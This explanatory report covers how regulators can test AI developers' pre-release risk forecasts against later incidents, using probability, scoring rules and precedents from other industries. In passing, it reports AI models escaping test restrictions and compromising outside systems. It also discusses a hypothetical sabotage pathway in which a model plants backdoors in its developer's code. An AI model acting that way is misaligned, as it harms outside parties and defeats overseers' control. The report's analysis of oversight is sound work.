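# Using realised incidents to test a developer's pre-deployment risk forecasts

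## The problem, with a simple example

Before a company releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, it tests the model and estimates the risk of harm from releasing it. The estimate may be a number, such as 1%, or a word, such as "moderate". This report is about what people can conclude about that estimate once the harm has or hasn't happened, especially regulators, who know far less about the model than the company does.

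A fictional developer, Arden, forecasts a 1% chance that its new model will cause a serious incident in its first year. Arden defines a serious incident as the model, while working as an agent (carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision), breaking into someone else's computer system and doing at least $10 million of damage. Eight months after release, the model causes such an incident.

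Arden's forecast may have been correct even though the incident happened, because a 1% forecast means that such an incident happens in one such case out of a hundred. Suppose a hundred developers each release a model with a true risk of exactly 1%, each forecast that risk correctly, and their outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of them has an incident is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. More likely than not, some developer in that group will face angry hearings over a correct forecast, while those without incidents will face none.

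Arden's defence that "1% events happen" is incomplete, because a developer could forecast 1% for every model it released and give the same defence after every incident. Incidents also happen when the risk is higher than stated, and they happen more often. The useful comparison is therefore between Arden's 1% and a specific alternative. From here on, the alternative is that the true risk was 10% and that Arden understated it, by mistake or by design. The incident is ten times as probable if the risk was 10% as it is if the risk was 1%, and statisticians call this ratio the likelihood ratio. How much the incident should change anyone's view depends on how plausible an understatement looked beforehand, which requires a separate calculation.

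The 10% figure is only an example. A regulator might have wanted the release delayed over a risk that high, but an incident would still have been a surprise. A developer that understates a 10% risk as 1% has a 90% chance of getting through the year without an incident, and its forecast will then look accurate.

### The terms

Arden's statement is a *risk forecast* (also called an *ex ante estimate*), which is a developer's estimate, made before release, of how likely a harm is or how often a failure will occur. Arden's forecast gives a probability for a yes-or-no event, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes is the simplest kind of probabilistic forecast. Other forecasts give a rate, such as the number of bad answers per million conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for instance, compared pre-release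 estimates of how often a model would misbehave with the rates in actual use. Rates are much easier to check, because a frequent failure produces enough cases to measure how often it occurs.

An *incident* is an event after the forecast in which a model causes or helps cause harm. If an operator had caught Arden's model inside the other company's system before it did any damage, that would have been a *near miss*, in which a safeguard or an assumption fails but the forecast harm does not occur. A near miss does not count as the event Arden gave a 1% chance, but it is still evidence about the safeguards that estimate relied on.

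*Exposure* is the amount of use, in conversations, agent-hours or years of deployment, over which an incident could have happened. It increases greatly at release. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a developer may test a system on thousands or even millions of inputs, and that the system may then receive billions. If a failure occurs once in a hundred million inputs, a test on a million inputs has about a 1% chance of showing it even once, while a billion inputs in real use would produce about ten cases. Arden's forecast fixes the exposure at one year but doesn't specify how much the system will be used in that year.

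*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 1% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 1% chance happen. It can't be judged from a single release, and judging it for 1% forecasts takes a large number of them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes fifty independent 1% forecasts has a 61% chance of seeing no incidents, which is the same record as that of a forecaster who said 1% when the true risk was zero.

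A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A common one squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0, so lower scores are better. After the incident, Arden's 1% forecast scores (0.01 − 1)², or 0.98, while a 10% forecast would have scored 0.81. If there had been no incident that year, the scores would have been 0.0001 and 0.01.

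Such a rule is *proper* if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper rules encourage a forecaster "to make careful assessments and to be honest". The squared difference is a proper rule. If Arden's staff privately believe 10%, they can expect a score of 0.090 by publishing 10% and 0.098 by publishing 1%. The honest forecast has the better expected score, but the difference might be too small to matter to a company with a product to launch.

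Finally, a *backtest* compares past forecasts with what then happened. Arden's one release provides only one data point. A regulator with several years of forecasts from a dozen developers could run a more informative backtest.

### Inaccurate, unreasonable, dishonest

After the incident, critics will say that Arden's estimate was inaccurate, that it was unreasonable when Arden made it, and that it was dishonest. They will usually make these accusations together, but any of them can be true without the others.

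*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three ways in which a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is a match between the forecast and what the forecaster really judged, quality is a match between the forecast and the weather, and value is the benefit to people who act on it. An inaccurate forecast lacks quality, but it lacks consistency only if it was also dishonest. Checking consistency takes different evidence from checking quality. In a study of weather forecasts, Brooks and Doswell (1996) reported that they could not assess consistency. A table of forecasts and observations does not contain the forecaster's private opinion. For Arden, that opinion would be in drafts, internal estimates and emails.

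Murphy's list does not include reasonableness. The Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR defines consistency as a match between the forecast and the forecaster's best judgement, based on his or her knowledge. The definition does not cover whether that knowledge was any good. When a developer forecasts a kind of event that has hardly ever happened, the quality of that knowledge is a large part of whether the forecast was reasonable.

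Some variations on the story show that one accusation can be true without another. Suppose that Arden tested thoroughly and its evidence pointed to 1%, but the true risk was 10%. This can happen even to a careful developer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argued in *Deployment corrections* that testing before release will miss some risks because they exist only outside the bounded setting of a test, for example when a model interacts with other systems or is used by an inventive criminal. People also find ways to make a model more capable after its release. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. Agent software that used to hit the limit a few minutes into each hour becomes practical, and an opposition group soon uses it to destabilise a small country's government. A forecast that failed this way was inaccurate. Whether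 it was also unreasonable depends on whether the developer should have seen the change coming, which is hard to deny if the developer raised the limit itself.

Suppose instead that Arden's staff sincerely believed in 1%, but had tested the model with fewer attempts and worse tools than customers would obviously give it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of current evaluations, and also warns that measuring what a model can do is not enough to measure risk. If Arden turned a weak test result straight into "1%", its estimate was unreasonable, and would have been just as unreasonable if the year had passed without trouble.

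Or suppose that Arden's safety team estimated the risk at 10% in an internal memo and the company published 1%. That is dishonest even if the team overestimated the risk and the true figure was 1%, because Arden did not believe the number it published.

The incident is direct evidence only about the forecast's accuracy. To support the other two accusations, a regulator needs facts about what Arden knew, did and wrote down before the release.

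### Why the question matters now

Release decisions rest largely on developers' own assessments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026, companies and governments rely partly on model evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. But there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The report adds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

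Outside checks have been limited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies and found that almost none of them secures genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. The index itself cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that they report truthfully. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces.

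Since 2026, there have been serious incidents to compare with the assessments. In the best known, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because this happened before release, it is more relevant to a developer's claims about containment than to a forecast like Arden's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI afterwards promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

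The promise is proving narrower in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) examined the terms. OpenAI may withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Another, Transluce, has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to discount the article's tone, but the terms it cites come from OpenAI's and the assessors' own announcements. While access is this limited, comparing the forecast with what happened is one of the few checks that do not depend wholly on the developer's permission.

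That comparison is part of what risk managers call *post-deployment assessment*, which Ziosi's survey describes as monitoring and reviewing systems after release, both to compare real outcomes with prior risk analyses and to catch new risks. IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques that is not specific to AI, also stresses comparing predicted and actual outcomes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for monitoring after release as part of risk analysis.

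According to the survey, what is missing is mainly data. Information on where and how people use models is limited, and researchers often have to piece it together from voluntary self-reports, surveys and public registries. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some high-level usage statistics, but disclosure overall is sparse. Logs and flaw reports from applications built on the models are inconsistent, rarely follow a common standard and raise privacy problems. Public collections of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, are modelled on arrangements in aviation and cybersecurity, but contributing is voluntary and the collections do not work together. A regulator trying to check a rate of harm needs to divide incidents by usage, and the data on both are incomplete.

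The forecasts are no better. Ziosi and colleagues found little research that uses explicit measures of risk for frontier AI. Rare and severe harms have little or no history, so a developer may have to rely on experts' estimates, and the limits of that method have not been studied much in this field. A number like Arden's 1% would often come from such estimates.

Developers also don't reliably use what they learn after a release in their next assessment. O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that they do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind at 10% on this point because its framework had no formal mechanism for adding risks discovered after deployment to its risk modelling.

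The survey deliberately proposes no remedies, but it sorts the problems by kind. It classes linking usage, application and harm data, so that they can inform and correct a risk analysis, as a challenge to traditional risk management. It lists the shortage of incentives to monitor thoroughly under shortcomings in implementation, a category for cases where people broadly agree on what to do but have not done it.

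## What a forecast must state before an outcome can count against it

Arden's forecast is less precise than it looks, because Arden and a regulator could agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether it was the event Arden had given a 1% chance.

### The parts of a testable forecast

A testable forecast includes an event, a probability or rate, a period, an exposure, the conditions under which it applies, a measuring procedure and a model version. Arden's forecast includes only an event, a probability and a period.

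Many real forecasts don't define the event as well as Arden does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the term, without a numerical threshold. One of the threats is sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise this risk a great deal, for example by half. The event is therefore a change in a probability, which nobody can observe. If a model did tamper with safety research, investigators could confirm the tampering and still disagree about whether it had made a catastrophe 5% or 50% more likely.

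People compare the outcome with the forecast's probability, which means little without a period. If Arden had forecast only "1%", some readers would take it as 1% a year and others as 1% a month, and twelve independent months at 1% give an 11% chance over the year. The summary of Anthropic's February report gives a rating for each risk but no period. Anthropic planned a new report every three to six months, so a reader might assume that each rating applies until the next report, or for as long as the models are in use.

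Arden's forecast states a period but not the exposure, meaning how much use it assumes in that period. Suppose its analysts assumed ten million agent-hours in the first year, and customers used a hundred million. If every hour carries the same small risk, the chance of an incident rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The chance would be that high even if Arden's estimate of the risk per hour were exactly right. Arden might be at fault for underestimating demand, but that is a different error from underestimating how dangerous the model is.

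Aviation regulators avoid this problem by setting risk limits per unit of exposure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. At that limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year has about a 1% chance of such a failure each year, and anyone can redo the calculation if the fleet grows. British nuclear regulators similarly limit the risk of death per plant-year.

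Someone also has to decide whether the event happened. If Arden's victim claims $12 million, including lost business, and its insurer accepts only $7 million for repairs, whether the incident crosses Arden's $10 million line depends on whose figure counts. The event may also go unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside users, apart from ordinary channels for voluntary reports. A count of zero from those users would be weak evidence that nothing had happened.

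A forecast must state which versions of a model it covers, because developers keep changing their models. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test, as Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incident came before the February rating, so it can't count as an outcome of that forecast. If an early version did the same thing after a rating for "Opus 4.6", people would need to know whether the rating covered early versions before counting the incident against it. A company-wide assessment needs a cut-off date for the same reason. Anthropic's August report covers the period to 15 July, and the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, is dated 24 July, so an incident involving Opus 5 would test the system card and not the August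 report.

### Verbal ratings

Anthropic has published a series of risk ratings in words. In a pilot report for the company, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company used almost the same words for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it again rated the risk "very low" but said it was higher than for earlier models, and by August it had changed the rating to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

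No single outcome would contradict "very low but not negligible", because the phrase is compatible with both a catastrophe and the absence of one. The April comparison is a little easier to test. If the newer model misbehaved less often than its predecessors in similar use, the comparison would look wrong, although "very low" could still be right.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rating has changed. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic described the overall alignment risk (the risk that comes from a model's own unwanted behaviour) as "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published a few weeks later, reports that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. Mythos 5 was the most capable model that the company had trained, so "low" may have referred to Mythos 5 rather than Fable 5. The difference may also reflect loose wording.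 If Anthropic had given a number for each named model, readers could tell whether the rating had changed.

People can agree on a phrase but mean different probabilities by it. In 1951 a group of American intelligence officials agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

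Official definitions only partly solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In an experiment published in 2009 by David Budescu and colleagues, 223 people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities that the authors meant. Their estimates were less extreme than the official definitions and varied with their politics and their views on climate change. A larger study that Budescu and colleagues published in 2014, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, also found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. In both studies, readers came closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

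How much an incident counts against a forecast can depend on what probability the reader takes its wording to mean. Suppose a developer uses "very low" to mean one in ten thousand, and a regulator takes it to mean one in twenty. An incident would be 1,000 times as probable if the true risk were 10% as it would be on the developer's figure, but only twice as probable as on the regulator's. The incident would therefore be very strong evidence against what the developer meant, but weak evidence against what the regulator understood.

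Outside review doesn't remove the ambiguity. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR and Anthropic could both sincerely endorse that phrase even if their probability estimates differed by a factor of a hundred. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also grades the individual claims beneath its overall rating, using terms such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Unless each grade corresponds to a range of probabilities, Anthropic could respond to an incident by moving one claim up a grade and leaving the rest unchanged.

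According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries very rarely set limits on risk in words.

### Findings about capability

Some developers compare a model's assessed capabilities with a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" capability levels, and Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A finding that a model is below such a level is a claim about its capabilities, so evidence about those capabilities can contradict it, but whether harm occurs usually can't.

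In February, for instance, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups to produce novel chemical or biological weapons. A controlled trial would contradict this judgement if expert teams did much better on suitable stand-in tasks with the model than without it. A year without an attack would not confirm the judgement, because few groups attempt one. An attack by someone who had used the model would not necessarily refute it either, because the attacker might have succeeded without the model.

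A precautionary finding that a model is capable is a decision about safeguards. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. If the model later proved unable to help with the known kinds, Anthropic would have been cautious, but its forecast would not have failed.

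The measuring procedure can also be a weak point. Anthropic rated the risk that Opus 4.6 would automate research as "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this rating rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. Another 16 people might have judged the same model differently. Someone else could repeat the measurement if it used a fixed set of entry-level research tasks with a pass mark chosen in advance.

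Developers also revise their thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research after readers found the wording unclear, and the August report lists further updates to that threshold and to the one for novel weapons. Clarifying an ambiguous definition is sensible, but a finding has to be judged against the wording in force when the company made the finding. Otherwise a developer could avoid an awkward result by redefining the threshold.

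*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety policy by the research centre GovAI, notes that under the previous policy a model that reached a higher threshold would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Switching to risk estimates would not remove that incentive. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

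This approach adds a second claim that an outcome can contradict, which is that the risk from models below the threshold is acceptably low. If a model judged to be below the threshold gave decisive help in the kind of attack the threshold was meant to prevent, the company either misjudged the model or set the threshold too high. If the company had accepted a small remaining risk, though, a single attack might have been bad luck instead.

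### Rates and risk models

If a developer forecasts ten bad answers per million conversations, with a margin of error, a measured rate well outside that margin counts against the forecast. A current example is OpenAI's estimates of misbehaviour, which the company preregistered before comparing them with real use. The comparison still needs the same definition of a bad answer, and the same way of counting them, before and after release.

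For rarer harms, researchers have started to build quantitative risk models from experts' estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, sets out a six-step procedure. The researchers choose representative attack scenarios, build a risk model for each, and use threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk when little or no AI is used. They then select indicators of how much AI might help, such as benchmark scores, and estimate what a given score implies for each factor in the model. Finally, they combine the estimates across experts and factors.

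Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the nine scenarios, and nine experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see a summary of their colleagues' answers and revise their own. Language models also produced estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. With so few people, the result might depend heavily on who took part. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on experts by pointing to American nuclear regulators, who use expert estimates for the risks of power plants.

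Such a model's total may take years to test, but its steps can be tested sooner. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* gives the example of lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from a first point of entry. The analysts might conclude that attackers without a language model very rarely get past this step. If investigations then showed that unaided attackers often got past it, the estimate would be wrong even though no catastrophe had occurred. This test is possible only if the developer publishes the estimate for each step, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

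The estimated contribution of AI is harder to check than the total risk because it is the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it, and only the world with AI exists. A count of attacks can show that the forecast total was too low, but people could still disagree about whether AI or something else caused the excess.

A survey can also produce a forecast with most of the necessary parts. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts about 24 AI risks from 2025 to 2030. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices. After 2030, assessors could decide which level of harm had occurred and grade the answers with a scoring rule. But if governments changed their practices before then, the experts could reply that their forecasts no longer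 applied.

### Forecasts with conditions

Arden would probably want to add the condition that the forecast holds only while its safeguards are on. This is reasonable, because an incident with the safeguards off doesn't test a forecast of low risk with them on.

Anthropic reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. The incidents may count against claims about how well the tests were isolated, but they don't directly test how often a released model would do the same with its safeguards on.

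A condition can also make a forecast impossible to contradict. If Arden forecast a 1% risk "provided that the safeguards work as intended", every incident would show that they had not worked. People need to be able to check the condition without knowing whether an incident happened. Arden could instead make the forecast conditional on a particular filter running on at least 99.9% of agent sessions, which people could check in its logs. If a customer then tricked the model into an attack while the filter was running, the incident would count against the forecast, because the filter exists to stop such tricks.

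The same applies to access. A forecast about use by vetted customers does not cover a thief who steals the model, unless Arden includes theft. It does cover a vetted customer who turns out to be a criminal, because Arden is also vouching for the quality of the vetting.

Arden should also forecast how likely the condition is to fail. Suppose it estimates a 0.5% risk of an incident in a year with safeguards on, a 20% risk in a year with a serious lapse, and a 2.5% chance of such a lapse. The overall risk is 0.975 × 0.005 + 0.025 × 0.2, or just under 1%, and about half of it comes from years with a lapse. An incident during a lapse doesn't test the 0.5% figure, but the lapse counts against the 2.5% figure, even if it causes no incident.

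If a developer's only forecast assumes that its filters are on, a lapse in the filters doesn't contradict that forecast, however long it lasts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the filters had been off for these chats over eleven months.

Conditions can also change gradually. In February, Anthropic wrote that it would consider severe sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing the models' work. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight. A company can move from one situation towards the other without the condition failing on any particular day. A forecast could therefore set a limit, such as a maximum share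 of new code that no person has reviewed, beyond which the developer has to issue a new forecast.

### What happened to environmental predictions

Environmental regulation is the closest precedent for checking developers' predictions. Before governments approve a mine or a dam, they often require an environmental impact statement that predicts the project's effects. The company behind the project has an interest in mild predictions. Some years later, researchers compared such predictions with what had happened.

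Paul Culhane's 1987 audit checked 239 predictions from 29 American environmental impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, but only about 30% were close to the outcome without any qualification. Most of the predictions gave no quantity, and a prediction such as "minor effects on fish" is hard to prove false. The small number of clear errors is therefore weak evidence that the predictions were accurate.

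In 1991, Ralf Buckley found adequate monitoring data for only about 3% of the Australian environmental impact statements he considered, which numbered as many as a thousand. Among the predictions that were numerical, important and testable, average accuracy was 44%, where 100% means the actual effect exactly matched the prediction. Accuracy averaged 33% where effects turned out worse than predicted and 53% where they were as predicted or milder. These figures come from the few projects with good data, and predictions for the other projects may well have been less accurate.

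The American predictions were often too vague to test, and in Australia there was usually nothing to test predictions against. A rule that made AI developers publish numbers would solve only the first problem. The environmental auditors also had an easier task in one respect, because a dam certainly changes a river and someone can measure by how much, whereas a serious AI incident with a 1% chance usually doesn't happen.

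### A rating rewritten

Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic outcomes "substantially enabled" by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Catastrophes are too rare and too hard to trace to their causes to test this rating, so a testable version needs an earlier event. Anthropic's own analysis uses eight pathways that are harmful intermediate steps. In one, the model inserts backdoors (hidden means of access) into the company's code for later models to exploit. The testable version below uses this pathway, with invented numbers.

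| Part | In the original rating | In a testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Catastrophic outcomes that the model's misaligned actions substantially enable | The model inserts a backdoor that nobody requested into code that Anthropic adopts, and reviewers confirm it |
| Probability | "Very low but not negligible" | 2% |
| Period | Not specified | 1 March to 31 August 2026 |
| Exposure | Not specified | 500,000 adopted code changes written mainly by the model, with the probability adjusted if the number differs |
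| Conditions | The findings on training, alignment, capabilities and safeguards hold | Automated review runs on at least 99% of these changes, and only employees can give the model coding tasks. Anthropic separately forecasts a 5% chance that either condition fails |
| Measuring procedure | Not specified | Outside reviewers examine every change that the automated review flags, and a random 2,000 of the rest |
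| Model version | Claude Opus 4.6 | The released version of Opus 4.6, excluding earlier versions and the variant with reduced refusals |

The forecast concerns backdoors that reviewers confirm, so the size of the random sample matters. If the automated review missed every backdoor and the model put one into one change in a thousand, a random sample of 2,000 changes would have an 86% chance of including at least one. At one change in 100,000, the chance would be only 2%, even though the full 500,000 changes would contain about five backdoors. A confirmed backdoor in July would count against the forecast. Six months without a confirmed backdoor would be good evidence against frequent backdoors, weak evidence against rare ones, and hardly any evidence about the other seven pathways.

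## How much one incident, or none, says about a probability

The likelihood ratio from Arden's incident is 10, so by Bayes' rule the odds that Arden understated the risk are now 10 times what they seemed before the incident. These new odds can be converted into a probability.

Suppose a regulator thought there was a 20% chance that the true risk was 10%, and an 80% chance that Arden's 1% was right. The odds of an understatement were 20 to 80, or 0.25. The incident raises them to 2.5, a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71%. A regulator who trusted Arden more and started at 5% would end at 34%. Both have reasoned correctly about the same incident, but one now thinks Arden probably understated the risk and the other thinks it probably didn't. If Arden forecast 1% again for the following year and had a second incident, the two regulators would reach 96% and 84%.

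A regulator could base the starting probability on how often similar forecasts have proved too low, or on the quality of Arden's tests. Either way it is a judgement, and writing it down before the release stops the regulator from adjusting it to suit the outcome.

How strongly one incident counts against a 1% forecast also depends on the alternative. The likelihood ratio is only 2 if the alternative is a true risk of 2%, and 50 if it is 50%. The ratio can never exceed 100, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A regulator who doesn't know how large the understatement might be can average over the possibilities. If 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% seem equally likely, their average is 9.25% and the ratio is 9.25, close to the ratio for 10% alone.

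An incident is stronger evidence against a lower forecast. If Arden had forecast 1 in 10,000, the same incident would have moved the more trusting regulator from 5% to 98%.

### What quiet years show

A year without an incident has a probability of 99% if Arden was right and 90% if the true risk was 10%, a ratio of 1.1 in Arden's favour. The regulator who started with a 20% probability that the true risk was 10% would move only to 18.5%, and would still be at about 9% after ten quiet years. It takes about 25 quiet years to offset one incident. This need not be unfair to developers, because one whose 1% forecasts are correct will have about 99 quiet years for every incident, far more than the 25 it needs.

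Medical statisticians have a shortcut for records that contain no events. If each trial carries a risk p, the chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher risk would have produced an event at least 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided n is above 30. After 300 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident that its risk is below 1%.

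The rule of three requires 3,000 trials without an event to support a claimed risk of 1 in 1,000. If the risk is per year of deployment, twenty models would have to run for 150 years to reach that number. If it is per conversation, a popular model could reach it almost immediately, and the work would be in checking the conversations for events.

A developer whose claim of 1 in 1,000 is exactly right would usually fail this test, because at that risk the chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an event is only 5%. At a true risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A developer can therefore expect to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 this way only if the true risk is well below that, and a developer that does not reach 3,000 trials without an event may still be right.

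The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use it to assign frequencies to side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, this can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. In a trial of 300 patients, every side effect that didn't occur gets the same 1% limit, including those the drug never causes.

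A count of zero incidents also depends on how people looked for them. When a drug is reported to have no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. Some harms would also happen without the suspected cause. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculated that finding no liver trouble in 1,250 patients would put the risk from an inhaled painkiller below 2.4 per 1,000. But some liver trouble was expected among so many patients whatever the drug did, so the study included a comparison group that didn't receive it. Break-ins to computer systems also happen without AI, so a regulator who counted all of them would need to know how many to expect without it.

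*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) argues that the accident-free record of India's nuclear plants proves little about their safety. India's prime minister had treated that record as proof of safety in 2011, when it covered 335 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and called it "impeccable". By the time of Raju's analysis, the total was 394 reactor-years. Even if Indian reactors had a serious accident once in every 1,000 reactor-years on average, they would have had a 67% chance of running that long without one. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the accident rate at about 1 in 130 reactor-years.

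Bayes' rule can also produce an estimate from a record with no incidents, but the estimate then depends heavily on the starting assumption. Statisticians sometimes use starting assumptions meant to express ignorance, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different versions can give conflicting advice. After ten years without an incident, for example, one common version puts Arden's yearly risk at 8.3% and another at 4.5%. The article recommends using all the available information instead, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

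### How many forecasts a test needs

A regulator can learn little from one forecast, so it needs to collect more. Whether it has enough depends on the test's *statistical power*, which is the chance that the test detects an error of a given size if the error exists.

With 100 independent forecasts of 1%, a regulator should expect about one incident. If it objects to four or more, it has a 1.8% chance of objecting when the forecasts are right and a 74% chance when the true rate is 5%. With only ten forecasts, if it objected to two or more incidents, it would have a 9% chance of objecting when the true rate is 5%.

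The table uses the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of objecting to correct forecasts below 5%.

| Forecasts of 1% | Incidents needed to object | Chance of objecting if true rate is 1% | If 2% | If 5% | If 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9% | 26% |
| 30 | 2 | 3.6% | 12% | 45% | 82% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 14% | 74% | 99% |

A regulator with ten forecasts has little chance of detecting even a tenfold understatement. If it announced that the outcomes had not contradicted any developer's forecasts, it would be reporting a result that was likely even if the forecasts had understated the risk tenfold. A hundred forecasts are too few to reliably detect a twofold error, and detecting one more than 80% of the time takes about 1,000.

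### Pooling forecasts

No developer will soon make 100 independent forecasts of serious harm, but a regulator could reach that number by pooling forecasts from several developers. Twelve developers, each forecasting three harms for each of three models, would supply 108. The probabilities don't have to be equal, because the expected number of incidents is their sum. For example, sixty forecasts of 0.5%, thirty of 1% and ten of 4% add up to one expected incident.

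A pooled test checks the whole group's forecasts, though, and the regulator may want to know about Arden's. If ten developers each make ten forecasts of 1%, and the true risk is 10% for Arden's and 1% for the others', the pooled test has a 12% chance of rejecting the forecasts. A test of Arden's ten forecasts alone has a 26% chance. Pooling Arden with nine accurate developers makes its error harder to detect. One developer whose forecasts are too low can also cause enough incidents to discredit the accurate forecasts pooled with its own.

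Raju describes a compromise for nuclear reactors, in which an analyst starts with the accident rate in the rest of the world, adjusts it for evidence that the country in question is safer or less safe, and then updates it with the country's own record. The adjustment can come from the frequency of minor incidents, which are common enough to compare. France, for example, had run its reactors for 1,874 reactor-years without a large release of radioactivity, while the rest of the world had five such releases in 13,373. If French reactors are twice as safe as others, as Raju supposes for illustration, the rest of the world's reactor-years count double, and the combined record is five releases in 28,620 reactor-years. A regulator could treat Arden in the same way, starting from the incident rate of other developers and adjusting it for how often Arden's models misbehave in small ways.

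Pooling also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is false when they share a cause. The Fukushima nuclear complex had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 in a year would be about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 one tsunami disabled 12 of them. General Electric had made the same assumption in 1966, when it reasoned that its reactors had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years.

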